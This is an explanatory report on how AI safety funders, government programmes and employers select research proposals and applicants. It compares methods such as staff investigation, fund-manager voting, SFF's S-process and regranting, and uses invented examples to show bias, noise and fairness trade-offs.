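# Fair and consistent evaluation of AI safety research proposals and job applicants

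## What does it mean to evaluate AI safety work and applicants fairly?

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than today's. One large branch is alignment, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes as finding ways to make AI do what people intend, without harmful side effects and while remaining under human control. Other researchers study how models work internally (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities, design safeguards that would hold even if a model misbehaved (control), or work out rules for companies and governments (governance).

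Funders, employers and training fellowships decide which AI safety work happens and who does it. Most people would agree that these decisions should be based on merit, but they agree much less on what that requires. Merit is also unusually hard to observe in AI safety.

### Who pays and who hires

Funding for AI safety has grown very fast. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $400 million. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. It directed over $1 billion to all of them in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

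Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, is a field-wide digest of thirteen funders. Manifund, itself a funding platform, warns that many of the numbers are best guesses, so they need checking against what the funders publish.

Manifund's figures for Coefficient Giving roughly agree with the funder's own. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking, reports $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and being on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. These sums cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and bringing them into the field). Manifund's 2025 figure is higher, probably because it adds up two whole funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general. Manifund's figure for the Survival and Flourishing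 Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, matches the $34.33 million in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

The OpenAI Foundation's figure is much less firm. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. That money is for biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients.

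| Funder | 2025, Manifund's figure | 2026, Manifund's figure | The funder's own statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1bn | $351M in 2025, over $1bn in 2026, on a narrower definition |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Over $130M in preparation, for AI resilience as a whole |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Over $75M in 2025 for all causes; its $200M target is no longer online |
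| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Up to $100M in 2026 for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | About $100M planned for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | $34.33M in 2025; $63.13M in the main round of 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | About $45M expected from its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | No yearly figures |
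| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | $10M programme in 2025; no total for 2026 |

The thirteen funders' combined total is about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice where one funder gives through another. Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 total and over half of the 2026 total, so its preferences strongly influence what the field looks like.

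Governments and companies add smaller amounts. UK AISI's Alignment Project has announced its first 60 grants and £27 million in total support. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, reported more than $5 million for 11 projects in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. At the small end, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. They total just under $35 million, according to its successor's launch post, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for one new organisation, Resolution.

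*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 technical and 500 non-technical, up from 400 in 2022. They work for AI companies, universities, government institutes and non-profits such as Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Most of the organisations on 80,000 Hours' job board rely largely on grants, so a funder often decides whether a job exists before an employer decides who gets it.

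### The shortage of grantmakers

Grantmakers investigate proposals and recommend or decide whether to fund them. There are very few grantmakers. A rough estimate from March 2026 put the worldwide total at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time posts, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. By November, Manifund counted 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams alone. If those 43 people commit $1 billion in 2026, that is about $23 million per person.

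Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. 80,000 Hours reports in a guide that other major funders have the same problem and that the field needs dozens more grantmakers. It also discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and that the guide's author used to work there, so its account is not fully independent.

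The severity of the shortage of evaluators depends on how much a funder wants to investigate before it pays. SFF distributes tens of millions of dollars a year with about a dozen part-time evaluators, who mostly judge applications that come to them. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research and often recruits the founders too, which takes far more hours per dollar. Either way, one or two people may decide whether a proposal gets funded, with nobody else to catch their mistakes.

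### Five proposals and two reviewers

Evaluators make two main kinds of mistakes, which an invented example can separate. Suppose two reviewers score five proposals, A to E, from 1 to 10. They know the people behind A, B and D, while C and E come from strangers. Years later, everyone can see what each proposal was really worth on the same scale, though real outcomes are never this clear. A and C succeed, and the other three fail. The table gives two sets of scores the reviewers might have produced.

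| Proposal | Applicant | Real worth | Biased scores: reviewer 1 | Biased scores: reviewer 2 | Noisy scores: reviewer 1 | Noisy scores: reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | known | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| B | known | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| C | stranger | 7 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| D | known | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | stranger | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

**Bias** is a systematic error that favours or disadvantages a kind of person or idea for reasons unrelated to merit. In the biased scores, both reviewers score strangers three points too low relative to people they know. If there were money for two grants, both reviewers would choose A and B, and C would lose to a weaker proposal.

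**Noise** is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. In the noisy scores, proposal A gets a 6 from one reviewer and a 10 from the other. Each reviewer's errors average zero within each group, known applicants and strangers, so neither group suffers, but individuals still do. Reviewer 1, deciding alone, would fund C and B and turn down A, the best of the five. Reviewer 2 would rank A first, with C and E tied for second.

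**Reliability** is how closely repeated or independent evaluations of the same cases agree, often given as a correlation from 0 to 1. It is 1 for the biased scores and about 0.15 for the noisy ones, so a funder who looked only at agreement would prefer the biased pair. The correlation also doesn't reflect that reviewer 2 is a point harsher on every proposal in the biased scores. This does no harm if both reviewers score every proposal, but if each proposal goes to only one of them, its score can differ by a point depending on which reviewer it happens to get.

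**Predictive validity** is how well a score given at selection predicts later performance. The average of the two biased scores has a correlation of 0.69 with real worth. The average of the two noisy scores has a correlation of 0.98, although the correlation for reviewer 1's noisy scores alone is only 0.62. The noisy reviewers' errors happen to cancel almost completely in this example, which can't be relied on with two real reviewers. In general, though, averaging scores from more independent reviewers reduces noise but does not reduce a bias they share.

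**AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two successes and three failures make six pairs. By average biased score, A beats all three failures, while C beats E, ties with D and loses to B. The AUC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. The average noisy scores put all six pairs in the right order, so their AUC is 1.

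A **conflict of interest** is a personal, financial or institutional stake that could sway an evaluator's judgement. Suppose reviewer 2 sits on the board of the organisation behind D. Reviewer 2's biased score for D was 4, which is exactly right, so a conflict can exist even when the score is accurate. A real funder can't check scores against the proposals' real worth, so it has to deal with the stake itself. The OpenAI Foundation has a clear conflict because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Zaremba writes that the field needs independent institutions to evaluate the safety of models, presumably including OpenAI's.

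### Three meanings of fairness

People may mean any of three things when they call an evaluation fair. Equal treatment means that every applicant faces the same criteria. Equal accuracy across groups means that verdicts are as trustworthy for one group as for another. In the example below, this means that a yes turns out right equally often for each group. Equal chances for equal merit means that equally strong applicants are equally likely to get a yes, whatever their group.

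These can diverge even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, suppose 100 applicants come with a referral, and 50 of them are strong. Another 100 answer an open call, and only 20 of them are strong, because an open call draws more people who are just trying their luck. All 200 take the same test with the same pass mark. In both groups, 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones pass.

| | Referred | Open call | Open call with a higher pass mark |
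|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants who pass | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Weak applicants who pass | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 | 3 of 80 |
| Share of passes that are strong | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| A strong applicant's chance of passing | 80% | 80% | 60% |

If referred and open-call applicants face the same pass mark, they are treated equally, and strong applicants in both groups have the same chance of passing. But 80% of the referred applicants who pass are strong, compared with only half of the open-call applicants who pass, and a funder who notices this will start to distrust the open call. Raising the pass mark for open-call applicants makes a pass equally reliable in both groups. However, the two groups are then no longer treated equally, and a strong applicant has a 60% chance of passing without a referral, compared with 80% with one.

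Grantmakers can resolve this by investigating the open-call applicants more thoroughly. If 16 strong and only 4 weak applicants passed, 80% of those who passed would be strong, and strong applicants would keep their 80% chance of passing. But this takes more of grantmakers' time, which the field is short of, and subjects one group to more scrutiny than the other.

Applying the same rule to everyone can also directly give equally strong applicants unequal chances. Suppose a funder requires every applicant to have a reference from someone it trusts. Nine of ten strong applicants inside the field's network have one, but only three of ten equally strong outsiders do, so the rule excludes seven strong outsiders and one strong insider. The funder can drop the requirement and lose the information the references provided, or waive it for outsiders and treat people differently. Arguments about fairness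 in selection often go unresolved because one side is defending the use of the same rule for everyone while the other is talking about who gets through.

### Why merit is hard to observe in AI safety

These calculations assume that someone eventually learns which applicants were strong. In AI safety, often nobody does, partly because researchers disagree about what would help. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. The OpenAI Foundation emphasises helping society adapt as AI's capabilities grow. An evaluator committed to either approach could fully understand a proposal for the other and still judge it irrelevant.

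SFF's 2025 results give some idea of how much careful people can disagree. The fund ran three tracks, each with its own evaluators. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, the Main track recommended $46,000, the Freedom track $1,561,000 and the Fairness track nothing. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got $754,000 from the Main track and nothing from the other two. The tracks had different aims and the allocation method also affects the amounts, so these gaps don't reflect disagreement alone. A funder that sets up separate tracks also presumably wants some of this variation, so some of it may not fit the definition of noise as "unwanted" variation.

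Outcomes could in principle settle such disputes, but they arrive slowly and unevenly. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, most early-stage grants will bring little or no return, and an occasional large success has to make up for the rest. This makes a grantmaker's record very hard to interpret. Suppose one grant in twenty is a large success. A grantmaker who makes twenty grants a year then has a 36% chance of having no large successes in a given year, and a colleague whose grants succeed twice as often still has a 12% chance. Telling the two apart would take many years of grants, possibly more than either spends in the job.

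Grantmakers get little feedback, so they rely on judgement. 80,000 Hours reports that they mostly use personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with peers and the results of similar grants, and that they use cost-effectiveness estimates less than grantmakers in some other fields. This may well be the best they can do, but it makes noise and bias hard to detect, because two people can follow the process faithfully and have nothing written down to compare.

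Some safety work may also do harm. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work, and the method then helped turn language models into commercial products. People still dispute whether it did more to make AI controllable or to speed up the race to build it. Grantmakers have told 80,000 Hours that they regret certain grants they consider harmful, including grants for advocacy that set off a political backlash and for poor research that discredited a promising approach. Reviewers who score proposals from 1 to 10 have no score for one that would do more harm than good.

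The AI safety community is small enough that evaluators often know the applicants and one another. Manifund's profiles show how much the funders overlap. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences on trustworthy AI. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, evaluates for Lightcone Commons and used to lead AI grantmaking at Astralis. Moskovitz's money reaches the field through Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons. Knowing an applicant can provide real evidence, since a former colleague may know things that an application form doesn't show. But when three funders reject the same applicant, their decisions may not be independent.

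Grantmakers keep in touch with the people they fund but not with those they reject. In the invented example, a funder following the biased scores would fund A and B, see one succeed and one fail, and perhaps conclude that its judgement was decent. It would hear nothing more of C. If C's author took another job after the rejection, there would be no success to reveal the funder's mistake. Employers are in the same position with the applicants they don't hire.

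## How do funders choose among research proposals?

Funders rarely find out what they missed by rejecting someone, so their selection method matters a lot. AI safety funders mostly use one of four methods. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate proposals and recommend which to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several outside evaluators what each proposal is worth and uses an algorithm to divide the money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sends proposals to expert reviewers and a board. Manifund gives individuals their own budgets, and each decides alone what to fund.

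### One grantmaker investigates

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Under its *Request for Proposals* (2025), applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. If the idea looked promising, staff asked for a full proposal with a research plan, a timeline, a budget and an outline of the organisation. For a small grant, they usually also needed only a short video call. For a larger one, they wanted to discuss their main doubts with the applicant. They aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

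Open Philanthropy gave applicants a list of 21 research areas, with a description of what it wanted in each, rather than a scoring sheet. Staff marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar in three: more transparent model architectures, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people. The funder acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew and was not a ranking by importance. Favouring familiar areas makes sense for a small staff, because people work faster and probably make fewer mistakes on subjects they know. But it also means that an applicant's chances depend partly on who works at the funder.

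Usually only one person besides the investigator has to approve a grant, so the funder has few formal procedures for settling disagreements. An investigator with doubts can raise them with the applicant. In 2025 the funder also answered some expressions of interest with "revise and resubmit", and kept the form open for three extra months so that those applicants could try again.

### Fund managers vote

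The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) investigates proposals and also votes on them. Its managing director, Caleb Parikh, also headed the Long-Term Future Fund, and the ARM team counts some of the older fund's grants as its own, so the two funds probably worked similarly.

According to *Our grantmaking process*, ARM Fund assigns each application to a principal investigator, who writes an assessment and scores the proposal from −5 to +5. Other fund managers can then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score exceeds a threshold, which it expected to set between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers then check approved applications for issues such as compliance with charity law, and almost all pass.

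Unlike a scale from 1 to 10, this one has negative scores for proposals that would do more harm than good. The ARM Fund particularly worries about work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe. Suppose two managers score a proposal +5 and +4, and a third expects it to do harm and scores it −3. The average is 2, so the proposal fails whether the threshold is 2.5 or 3. If two more managers scored it +4, the average would be 2.8, which passes at 2.5 but fails at 3. A single objection can therefore act almost as a veto in a small group, but it has less effect as more people vote.

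The managers read the investigator's assessment before scoring, so their scores are not independent. This saves them from repeating the research, but if the investigator has misjudged the proposal, the managers may well make the same mistake. Averaging the scores therefore removes less noise than it would if everyone had scored separately.

The fund's criteria include the applicant's track record, what extra money would add, what the fund would learn from the grant, and the theory of change, meaning a concrete account of how the work would make AI safer. The chance to learn was one reason its team backed Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety when other funders were sceptical, and it now considers that one of its better grants. The fund also practises "hits-based giving", which means accepting a high risk of failure where success would be very valuable. It might, for example, fund a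 niche policy proposal that could have no effect or could influence national governments. The voting rule doesn't entirely suit this aim, because a proposal that one manager loves and two find mediocre, with scores of +5, +1 and +1, averages 2.3 and isn't funded.

### The S-process

SFF's evaluators, called recommenders, have no fixed criteria beyond the funder's published priorities and apply their own views of what would help. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method together, and the "S" stands for "simulation".

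Recommenders enter a **marginal value function** for each application they evaluate, a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve normally slopes downwards, because a group's first $50,000 may pay for its best researcher and its tenth $50,000 for something less important. In early rounds, recommenders drew the curve with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends between those points.

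The algorithm then gives the recommenders turns (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On each turn, it assigns a small sum to the proposal that the recommender values most, given what each proposal has already received from anyone. The recommenders meet, discuss their differences and revise their curves. They choose topics by approval voting, in which people may vote for as many topics as they like. They don't have to agree, and the curves become final at the end of the last meeting.

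The funder also enters curves, but for recommenders instead of proposals. Each curve shows how valuable the funder thinks it would be to let a recommender direct the next dollar. The more the funder trusts a recommender, the more money that recommender directs. The funder can adjust the final amounts and always makes the final decision.

### Two recommenders and $60,000

In this invented example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $60,000 to divide among three proposals: an unusual theory of how AI agents behave, a benchmark for testing models, and a training course. The algorithm hands out $10,000 at a time. The table gives the value each recommender places on each successive $10,000.

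| | First $10,000 | Second $10,000 | Third $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: theory | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Ana: benchmark | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana: course | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben: theory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: benchmark | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben: course | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The funder trusts Ana slightly more. It values the first, second and third $10,000 directed by Ana at 9, 7 and 5, and those directed by Ben at 8, 6 and 4. In this simplified version, the recommender whose next $10,000 has the higher value gets the next turn, so Ana and Ben alternate.

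| Turn | Recommender | Choice | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Theory | 10 beats 6 for the benchmark and 3 for the course |
| 2 | Ben | Benchmark | 9 beats 8 for the course |
| 3 | Ana | Theory | 8 beats 4 for the benchmark's second $10,000 |
| 4 | Ben | Course | 8 beats 7 for the benchmark's second $10,000 |
| 5 | Ana | Theory | 5 beats 4 for the benchmark's second $10,000 |
| 6 | Ben | Benchmark | 7 beats 5 for the course's second $10,000 |

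The theory gets $30,000, the benchmark $20,000 and the course $10,000. The biggest grant goes to a project that Ben considers worthless.

A majority vote would have rejected the theory, since one vote out of two is not a majority. The ARM Fund's rule would probably have rejected it too, because if Ana scored it +5 and Ben −1, the average would be only 2. The benchmark (+4 and +5) and the course (+3 and +4) would both pass comfortably and could share the whole $60,000.

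Ben can't cancel Ana's enthusiasm by entering a low value, but he can try to change her mind or persuade the funder to trust her less. Suppose the funder lowers its values for Ana to 5, 3 and 1, and would value a fourth $10,000 directed by Ben at 2. Ben then gets four turns and Ana two, and each proposal, including the theory one, gets $20,000, a third of the money.

Ana values the benchmark's first $10,000 at 6, but she gives it nothing because Ben has already paid for the part she cares about most. A published table would show a zero beside her name, which a reader might mistake for a rejection. The zeros in SFF's results for its separate tracks could be misread in the same way.

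### What happened in SFF's 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed its process to favour proposals that at least one recommender is excited about. The 2025 results fit that description, as support was often narrow. Of the 88 recommendations it listed, 30 received money from only one of the three tracks and nothing from the average of all the recommenders. Each track had three or six recommenders, so this doesn't prove that a single person was behind each grant.

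Recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant, which puts an asterisk beside it but doesn't stop it. At least two of them disendorsed a grant to the company Ovelle Bio, which still received a recommendation of $667,000.

SFF also created an artificial recommender, which averaged everyone's curves with equal weight and directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. FAR AI, a research organisation, got $676,000 from the average and $10,000 from the Freedom track. PIBBSS, which supports research into intelligent behaviour, got nothing from the average and $1,002,000 from the Freedom track. The order in which the algorithm handed out money may explain some of this gap, but a funder that used only the average would probably have chosen a noticeably different set of grants.

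Funding also depends heavily on how much the funder trusts the recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected its Freedom and Fairness tracks to direct $2–4 million each. Both had three recommenders, but the Freedom track directed $13.99 million and the Fairness track $1.8 million. Tallinn's valuations of the recommenders presumably explain much of the difference. He can also bypass the process. In 2023 he gave $1 million on his own initiative to Max Tegmark's group at MIT, for which SFF recommended $223,000.

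### Recommenders' complaints

A recommender from an early round, in which SFF distributed about $9.6 million, later said that the curves rewarded applicants for asking for a lot. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose the value of the next dollar starts at 10 and falls in a straight line to zero at the largest sum the applicant could use, and the round's money runs out when values have fallen to 5. An applicant who could use $200,000 gets $100,000. If the same applicant persuades recommenders that $400,000 would be useful, the grant doubles to $200,000, though the work is no better. Recommenders can correct for this by bending the curve, but they apparently didn't do it enough in that round.

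The same recommender thought there was too much money for the number of well-known, credible projects. Most decisions therefore depended on whether a proposal was better than nothing, and applicants did well by fitting a familiar story and avoiding anything that made evaluators uncomfortable. This weakens the claim that the S-process backs unusual ideas. The algorithm helps proposals that only one recommender strongly favors, but recommenders with similar backgrounds may all overlook the same proposal.

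Turn-taking also tempts recommenders to free-ride. If Ana and Ben both love a project, Ana can enter a low value for it, let Ben fund it, and save her turns for projects that only she likes. The process relies on recommenders to enter their values in good faith. They discuss their valuations with one another, which probably discourages free-riding, and the early recommender found colleagues cooperative.

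Funders also have limited time. Under its 2026 rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires recommenders to skim every application that passes a first filter, but not to evaluate them all. To pass, an application usually needs a Speculation Grant, which is an early grant approved by a single trusted person. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can let in an application without one, but rarely do. So although the process is designed to preserve minority opinions, whether recommenders see a proposal usually depends on one person's decision.

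Habryka, one of the method's inventors, has since built a competitor, described in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026). The new system drops the Speculation Grant requirement, compulsory meetings, separate tracks and the special treatment of matching pledges, which raised the evaluations of applicants who agreed to find outside donors. It keeps the main idea that evaluators put projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can do the same for evaluators, and nobody can veto anyone else's grant. When funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if funders with $1 million and $3 million both want a project to have $100,000, they pay $25,000 and $75,000. If the larger funder wants the project to have $150,000, it pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

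The evaluators, who earn 2% of the money they direct, don't have to read every application. This lets them focus on subjects they know, but an application outside their specialities might get no careful reading. Lightcone Commons also accepts applications from elsewhere. For example, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a funding call with an October 2026 deadline, lets applicants agree to have their proposals shared with Lightcone Commons. Sharing saves applicants work, but it could give the same evaluators control over more of the field's money.

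### The government panel

AISI opened the first round of its Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. The coalition behind it includes public bodies, philanthropic funders and AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million.

Applicants to AISI's Alignment Project first submitted an expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed them 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. After checking eligibility, reviewers applied five criteria, which AISI's *How to apply* describes in detail.

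| Criterion | What AISI looks for |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the project's aims, preferably in a priority area |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives and methods, with a realistic timeline and budget |
| Innovation | Original work that goes beyond incremental improvement |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route by which others can use them |
| Team and resources | Relevant expertise and track record, clear roles and a justified budget |

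AISI gave no weights for these criteria, which can conflict. A new method may have no track record and no obvious timeline. Two reviewers could agree about the strengths and weaknesses of a proposal to use one and still disagree about whether to fund it, because one cares more about innovation and the other about feasibility.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those, about three in five. It therefore made its largest cut using short expressions of interest, before the expert reviewers and the moderation board had assessed any full proposals.

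AISI's original timetable allowed one week between the application deadline and the shortlist. At ten minutes each, 800 applications would take one person more than 130 hours to read once. AISI couldn't have known how many would arrive, and a team could share the work. But with that many applications, a formal process can easily end up making most of its decisions quickly.

Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their proposal's theory of change, plan and budget with a Research Sponsor, an expert assigned to help them. This should help good researchers who have never written a proposal of this kind, but only if they get through the first stage without help. The sponsors took no part in the final assessment, which is sensible because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will want it to succeed.

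Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals in depth, and a moderation board also considered them. In public research funding, such a board usually compares the reviewers' reports across all the proposals and agrees on a ranking. Some science funders settle the closest cases by lottery. AISI's guidance doesn't specify what its board does when reviewers sharply disagree. Each funder in the coalition can score applications by its own criteria, so one partner could presumably support a proposal that did not impress another.

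Applicants learn the outcome after each stage. AISI answered questions in a public document instead of by individual email, so that nobody could gain an advantage by asking privately. Successful teams report on milestones, usually receive their money monthly in arrears, and submit a final report for AISI to check. Paying in arrears protects public money, but a small organisation without savings may struggle to pay salaries while it waits.

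### The independent regrantor

A regrantor is someone who gets a budget from a funder and decides alone how to spend it. *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders, describes Manifund as a platform where regrantors give money to listed projects. Each regrantor uses whatever criteria they think important. Regrantors don't need a procedure for settling disagreements, since one can fund a project that another turns down. An applicant needs to convince only one regrantor, so they may never hear why the others passed.

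SFF's Speculation Grants work in a similar way. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the people who approve the grants, and these people can remain anonymous. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. If the later S-process round recommends a larger sum, SFF subtracts the early grant from it. If the round recommends less, the organisation keeps the full early grant. In 2025 the early grants exceeded the later recommendations by $0.59 million in total. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000, and the round later recommended $85,000.

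Lightcone Commons offers a comparable scheme for what it calls direct grantors. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round supports that project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. A grantor whose choices the round rejects gradually runs out of money. Grantors get feedback within months, whereas real outcomes might take years. But the scheme rewards them for predicting what the evaluators will like, even when the evaluators are wrong, so a grantor who backs a valuable project that the evaluators don't appreciate loses money. Habryka suggests that funders also top up the budgets of grantors whose past grants turn out well, which would reduce this problem if funders can tell which grants those are.

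### How the four compare

| | Speed | Openness to unusual ideas | Accountability | Dependence on one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating grantmaker | First reply in about two weeks, decision about two months after the full proposal | Depends on the investigator's interests; lower where managers must vote | To the funder; applicants may deal directly with the investigator | High, with a check by a second person or a vote |
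| S-process | Six to eight months for a round | High, if one recommender is enthusiastic | Published amounts and disendorsements; some recommenders anonymous | Moderate for each grant, high overall because the funder chooses and weights the recommenders |
| Government panel | Eight to ten weeks from deadline to decision, as planned | Innovation counts, but so do feasibility and track record | Published criteria, milestones and final reports | Low at the final stage |
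| Independent regrantor | Often within weeks | High, if one regrantor is enthusiastic | Mostly the regrantor's reputation and future budget | Almost complete |

Speed matters because researchers have rent to pay and other offers to consider. One reader of Habryka's announcement complained that a wait of two to five months would be longer than at other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that direct grants would be faster and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds.

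Eligibility rules can exclude an unusual applicant before anyone considers their idea. SFF recommends grants to independent researchers only if they have a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives the grant on their behalf. AISI welcomes independent teams on its web page, but its guidance requires applicants to name an academic institution, a registered non-profit or a company. Lightcone Commons accepts individuals and arranges sponsorship itself if their work counts as charitable.

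Accountability can mean that applicants know the rules or that someone answers for the result. AISI does best at telling applicants the rules, but responsibility for a bad grant is spread across sponsors, reviewers, a board and a coalition. A named regrantor may publish no rules, but everyone knows who is responsible for a bad grant. SFF is in the middle. It publishes how much money each track directed, but three of its twelve recommenders stayed anonymous in 2025, which makes their records harder to judge.

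### Discretion or panels?

Defenders of expert discretion argue that most of the value comes from a few big successes and that panels are bad at choosing them. Suppose one proposal has an 80% chance of producing work worth 1, and another has a 5% chance of producing work worth 40. The second has the higher expected value (2 versus 0.8), even though reviewers who mark it down for feasibility are right that it will probably fail. A single grantmaker can fund it without having to persuade a panel whose members would each object for a different reason. Discretion also saves time and lets grantmakers draw on their personal knowledge of applicants.

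The case for panels is strongest where a grant could do harm. If several people can each fund a project on their own, a harmful project will be funded if just one of them is too optimistic about it. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose six evaluators judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of being enthusiastic about an unusual but valuable proposal and a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about a harmful one. The table shows how often each proposal would be funded in this invented case.

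| | One enthusiast is enough | Two must be enthusiastic | Four must be enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but valuable proposal | 88% | 58% | 7% |
| Harmful proposal | 47% | 11% | 0.1% |

Requiring a majority blocks nearly all the harmful work, but also nearly all the unusual good work. Funding any proposal that has one enthusiastic evaluator lets through most of the good work and almost half of the harmful work. Requiring a second enthusiast removes about three-quarters of those harmful grants and about a third of the valuable ones. In practice evaluators talk to each other and share assumptions, so a second opinion would filter out less. The right number of enthusiasts also depends on how common harmful proposals are and how much damage they do compared with the good that valuable ones do. People in AI safety disagree about both, and a funder mainly worried about missing a breakthrough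 will reasonably choose a different rule from one who fears speeding up dangerous AI.

A funder could let individuals make small grants quickly and ask for a second supporter when the sum is large or the work could do harm. SFF and Lightcone Commons combine quick individual grants with slower rounds, but in both, one enthusiast can still get a proposal funded in the slower round. The quick grants aren't always small either. SFF's largest total of quick grants to one organisation in 2025 was $520,000, to the Secure AI Project, for which the full round later recommended $383,000.

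## How do employers and fellowships choose people, and do their tests predict good work?

Employers and fellowships can learn more about an applicant than a funder usually learns from a proposal, because they can watch the applicant work before they decide. Within months, they also see how the people they chose perform. But like funders, they learn little about the people they turned down, so it is hard to tell whether their tests predict good work.

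### The usual stages

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has a fairly typical process. According to its *Careers* page, applicants usually go through some combination of a code screen, take-home work tests, technical interviews, behavioural interviews and an in-person work trial of about two days. A code screen is a short programming test, and a work test is a graded task that resembles the job. In a behavioural interview, applicants typically describe how they handled past situations, and in a work trial they spend time working with the team. Employers tend to start with the quicker stages, because they can give a code screen to hundreds of people but a trial to only a few.

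References matter more in AI safety than this list suggests. In late 2025 MATS, which runs a large research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what organisations look for. The interviewees considered having worked with someone directly the strongest evidence, followed by an endorsement from a trusted colleague whose standards they knew. They gave less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references carried little weight, because professors tend to describe all their students as brilliant.

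The reason they gave was a shortage of senior researchers to supervise new staff. An organisation that can supervise only two more people needs both to be good hires. Some interviewees wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship but would produce less research. Others found even three months too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. AI companies often give the jobs of putting safety research into their products to engineers they already employ, so outsiders may never get to compete for those jobs.

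These interviews show what employers trust, which may differ from what predicts good work. MATS also stands to benefit from the conclusion that fellowships are a good way to observe people.

### How well do selection methods predict performance?

The best evidence on selection methods comes from jobs outside AI safety. Researchers usually report how well a method predicts job performance as a correlation, often with supervisors' ratings of the people hired. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, hundreds of studies before the 1970s found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3 for intelligence tests. Later researchers argued that these figures were too low, and their statistical corrections roughly doubled them to 0.5.

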